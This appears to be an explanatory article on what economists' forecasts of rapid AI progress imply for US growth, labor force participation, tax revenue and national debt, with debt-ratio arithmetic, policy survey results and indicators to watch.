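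CBO's closest published equivalent to a rapid-progress scenario seems to be its test of faster productivity growth. In the 2023 edition of *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, federal debt reaches 137 percent of GDP in 2053 if productivity grows half a percentage point faster than projected, and 228 percent if it grows half a point slower. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes a later version in which the faster growth holds debt at 113 percent. CBO didn't tie either version to a level of AI capability, and the half-point increase is only half of what the surveyed economists expect rapid progress to add to TFP growth in 2050.

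CBO director Phillip Swagel told a conference in October 2026 that the agency's next forecast, due in early 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and that future growth would be stronger, according to Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*.

The Federal Reserve's growth projections also look ordinary. In *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, lists the Fed's September 2026 figures among the estimates that put long-run growth at around 2 percent. The Fed staff paper by Carollo and colleagues covers only AI's effects so far.

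The survey would be less useful to a central bank than to a budget office. A central bank needs to know whether AI will raise spending before it raises the economy's capacity to produce, and a five-year average doesn't show which comes first. The survey's main questions also don't cover inflation or interest rates. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Higher productivity could later reduce inflation by lowering firms' costs.

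Researchers outside these agencies have published explicit AI scenarios. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four, and the Budget Lab at Yale has used the survey's forecasts to project the national debt.

### Why the spread matters more than the median

When economists are told to assume rapid AI progress, the 10th and 90th percentiles of their pooled distribution for growth in 2030 are 1.2 and 6.4 percent, compared with 0.7 and 4.6 percent in the unconditional forecast. The standard deviation is a third larger.

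After five years, the economy would be 6 percent larger if it grew by 1.2 percent a year and 36 percent larger if it grew by 6.4 percent a year. A budget that works at the median of 3.3 percent could fail badly at the lower rate, and the government would probably face a very different labor market at the higher one.

Under rapid progress, the economists' pooled distribution for labor force participation in 2050 is even wider, running from about 45 to 65 percent. In today's adult population of roughly 270 million, that difference is 54 million people. At 65 percent, participation would be higher than it is now, and existing programs for the unemployed might be enough. At 45 percent, most adults would neither work nor look for work, and a tax system that relies on wages would have to change.

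The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent on average, or about one in seven. If it happens, they see roughly another one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45 percent in 2050. The chance of both is

0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 2 percent

This probability is too low to justify rebuilding the tax system today, but high enough to justify cheap preparations, such as working out in advance how to pay benefits to many more people. The real chance may be higher, because LEAP's economists considered rapid progress more likely and most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress.

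Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts to show the full variety of views. They note that pooling this way can give the wrong odds even when each forecaster's own odds are accurate, so the exact percentiles may be inaccurate. They still conclude that policymakers can't plan only for the median, because uncertainty is greatest in the scenario where policy matters most.

### What faster growth would do to the national debt

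Governments care about debt relative to GDP, since a larger economy can support more debt. The ratio changes each year according to

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

where r is the interest rate on the debt after inflation, g is real GDP growth, and the primary deficit is the gap between spending and revenue before interest payments, as a share of GDP.

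Suppose debt starts at 100 percent of GDP, about its current level, the primary deficit is 2.1 percent of GDP, as CBO projects for 2036, and the real interest rate, r, is 2 percent. This rate is within the range that CBO (2026) implies for the early 2030s, when it expects inflation of 2 percent and interest rates of 3.1 percent on three-month debt and 4.4 percent on ten-year debt. At CBO's growth rate of 1.8 percent, the formula gives debt of 123 percent of GDP after ten years, close to CBO's own figure of 120 percent.

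The table applies the formula for 25 years.

| Assumptions | Growth | Real interest rate | Debt after 25 years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | 2.5 percent | 2.0 percent | 138 |
| Rapid progress, nothing else changes | 3.5 percent | 2.0 percent | 114 |
| Rapid progress, higher interest rates | 3.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 125 |
| The same, and labor's share falls | 3.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 131 |
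| Rapid progress, interest rates rise as much as growth | 3.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 138 |

An extra percentage point of growth reduces the debt-to-GDP ratio by 24 percentage points, but debt still grows faster than the economy. If interest rates also rise by one point, the reduction disappears, because the ratio depends almost entirely on the difference between the growth rate and the interest rate.

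Interest rates would probably rise somewhat. Faster growth gives firms more reason to borrow and households less reason to save, and CBO already expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of faster productivity growth. Lower debt would push rates down. According to Ma, Swagel estimates that each point on the debt ratio changes long-term rates by 0.015 points, so a ratio 24 points lower would reduce them by about 0.4 points.

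A falling labor share reduces tax revenue because the United States generally taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. The economists expect labor's share in 2050 to be 5 points lower under rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast. If the tax rate on labor income is 10 points higher than the rate on capital income, moving 5 percent of GDP from workers to owners of capital costs the government 0.5 percent of GDP a year. If that loss builds up gradually over the 25 years, debt ends about 6 points higher as a share of GDP. For the shift alone to cancel the whole gain from growth, the gap between the tax rates would have to be around 40 points, which is plausible only if much of the new capital income escapes tax.

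The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) is less worried about the tax base. It estimates that labor's share would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell at all. But revenue can keep growing in dollars and still fall behind GDP, which would worsen the debt ratio if spending kept up with GDP. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* is more pessimistic. It simulates AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce and finds that higher corporate profits don't make up for the lost taxes on labor unless the government raises corporate tax rates significantly.

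Estimates of the growth needed to stabilize the debt differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about the rest of the budget. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 3 percent is enough. CRFB puts the figure at 3.3 percent, and Swagel's rough answer was 5 to 6 percent. The formula above gives 4.2 percent. With interest rates of 4 to 5 percent before inflation and this year's primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, the formula gives results close to Swagel's.

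Both the formula and, apparently, Swagel's arithmetic hold the primary deficit constant as a share of GDP, so government spending grows as fast as the economy. CRFB's estimate is lower because it lets faster growth shrink the deficit itself. CRFB calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would reduce deficits by about $220 billion over ten years, provided Congress doesn't spend the additional revenue. Sheiner likewise points out in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* that growth helps the budget less if spending keeps pace with GDP.

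Supporting displaced workers would be one reason to spend more. The Budget Lab at Yale assumed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, which matches the economists' median under moderate progress, not rapid. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), debt in 2035 would be 118 percent of GDP without the AI boost and about 100 percent with it if nearly everyone kept working. If many people left the labor force, debt would be 108 percent of GDP with payments of $5,500 a year each, or 112 percent with payments of $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits. Job losses and the response to them could therefore offset 8 to 12 points of the 18-point reduction from faster productivity growth.

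### What the economists think of specific policies

The survey also asked about six policies, including retraining, a basic income and a job guarantee. Respondents estimated each policy's effect on growth and participation, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress, and said whether the government should adopt it.

The retraining program would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years, paid for by a small payroll tax. The economists' median estimate is that it would raise annual growth in 2030 by 0.1 points in the unconditional case and 0.2 points under rapid progress. Participation would rise by 0.5 points in the unconditional case and 1 point under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues calculate that one point is about 2.76 million people. A one-point rise would offset nearly half of the 2.2 points by which participation in 2030 is lower under rapid progress than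 under slow progress.

The economists expect retraining to work twice as well under rapid progress, which is odd. More people would need it, but it helps only if there are jobs that people can learn to do better or more cheaply than machines. If AI surpasses people at most tasks, such jobs should be harder to find. The economists may expect law and customer preference to protect many jobs, or they may have pictured weaker AI than the scenario describes. Several, though, wrote that automation might overwhelm such programs.

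Retraining was the most popular policy among economists, with 71.8 percent in favor. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult had 37.4 percent support, and a guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour had 13.7 percent. Public support for the last two was higher, at 47.9 and 57.1 percent. The economists expected the basic income to lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points and leave growth unchanged.

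The survey asked economists which policies they supported without assuming any scenario, so these levels of support don't show what they would want if AI progressed rapidly. Most respondents thought rapid progress unlikely, so they were probably judging the policies mainly for a more ordinary economy. An economist could oppose a basic income today and favor it once machines do most of the work. Some respondents predicted that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, but that doesn't mean they would support it.

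Each proposal also specified how it would be funded. The basic income required a 15 percent tax on all goods and services, and some economists objected to the tax. A legislator can't tell from the 37.4 percent how many economists would support the same payments with different funding.

### How the advice depends on the explanation

If economists raise their forecasts only a little because they expect bottlenecks, a budget office could use their median forecast of about 3.5 percent growth as its central estimate for a rapid-progress scenario, with a wide range around it. The forecast's accuracy would depend partly on legislators, since regulation and slow construction are among the most plausible bottlenecks. If a government made it easier to build power plants or to license AI doctors, growth could exceed the forecast.

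If the economists did not fully accept the premise of rapid AI progress, their 3.5 percent growth forecast would help the government plan for moderately fast progress, but the government would have no reliable forecast for the rapid scenario. A growth model with explicit assumptions might then be a better starting point.

Anchoring would also make the median too low, though perhaps not by much. If anchoring were as strong as in the experiment with real estate agents, the unanchored forecast would be 4.3 percent. In the debt example, with interest rates unchanged, growth of 4.3 percent leaves debt at 98 percent of GDP after 25 years instead of 114, so a bias of less than a percentage point could make stable debt appear to be rising.

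A growth forecast that is too low can be safer for budgeting than for labor policy. A treasury that expects too little growth will usually collect more revenue than it planned for. But if the same bias makes economists underestimate how much work AI will take over, a labor ministry that relies on their forecasts will prepare for too few displaced workers. A government unsure which explanation is right could therefore use the economists' median forecast to plan revenue and a more dramatic scenario to plan support for workers.

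### Measured effects and indicators to watch

So far, AI has affected investment much more clearly than productivity. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that spending on data centers and their equipment has risen sharply. Use of AI is growing quickly, but most firms use it little or not at all. The economists at the Fed think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, even though they can't yet see them clearly in the aggregate data. Swagel says CBO has detected faster TFP growth, but AI may not be the cause, since the pickup mostly began before generative AI.

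The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and coauthors, who found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link between those declines and whether firms had adopted AI.

The survey provides benchmarks for judging new data as they arrive. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030 in percent.

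| Indicator | Recent value | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35 | 8.0 | 24.2 |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.94 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Labor force participation rate | 62.6 | 61.5 | 59.3 |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |

The difference should appear earliest in the first two indicators, because their forecasts are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Participation and labor's share change slowly and for many other reasons. Unemployment would be a poor guide because the economists expect it to be only one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under slow.

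Together, the indicators could also help distinguish between the explanations. If AI reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario but assists only 8 percent of work hours, slow adoption is the main obstacle. If it assists a quarter of work hours and productivity still grows by only 2 percent a year, weak links are probably limiting the gains, although productivity growth can also look slow for several years while firms reorganize. Productivity growth well above 3.2 percent would suggest the economists' forecasts were too low.
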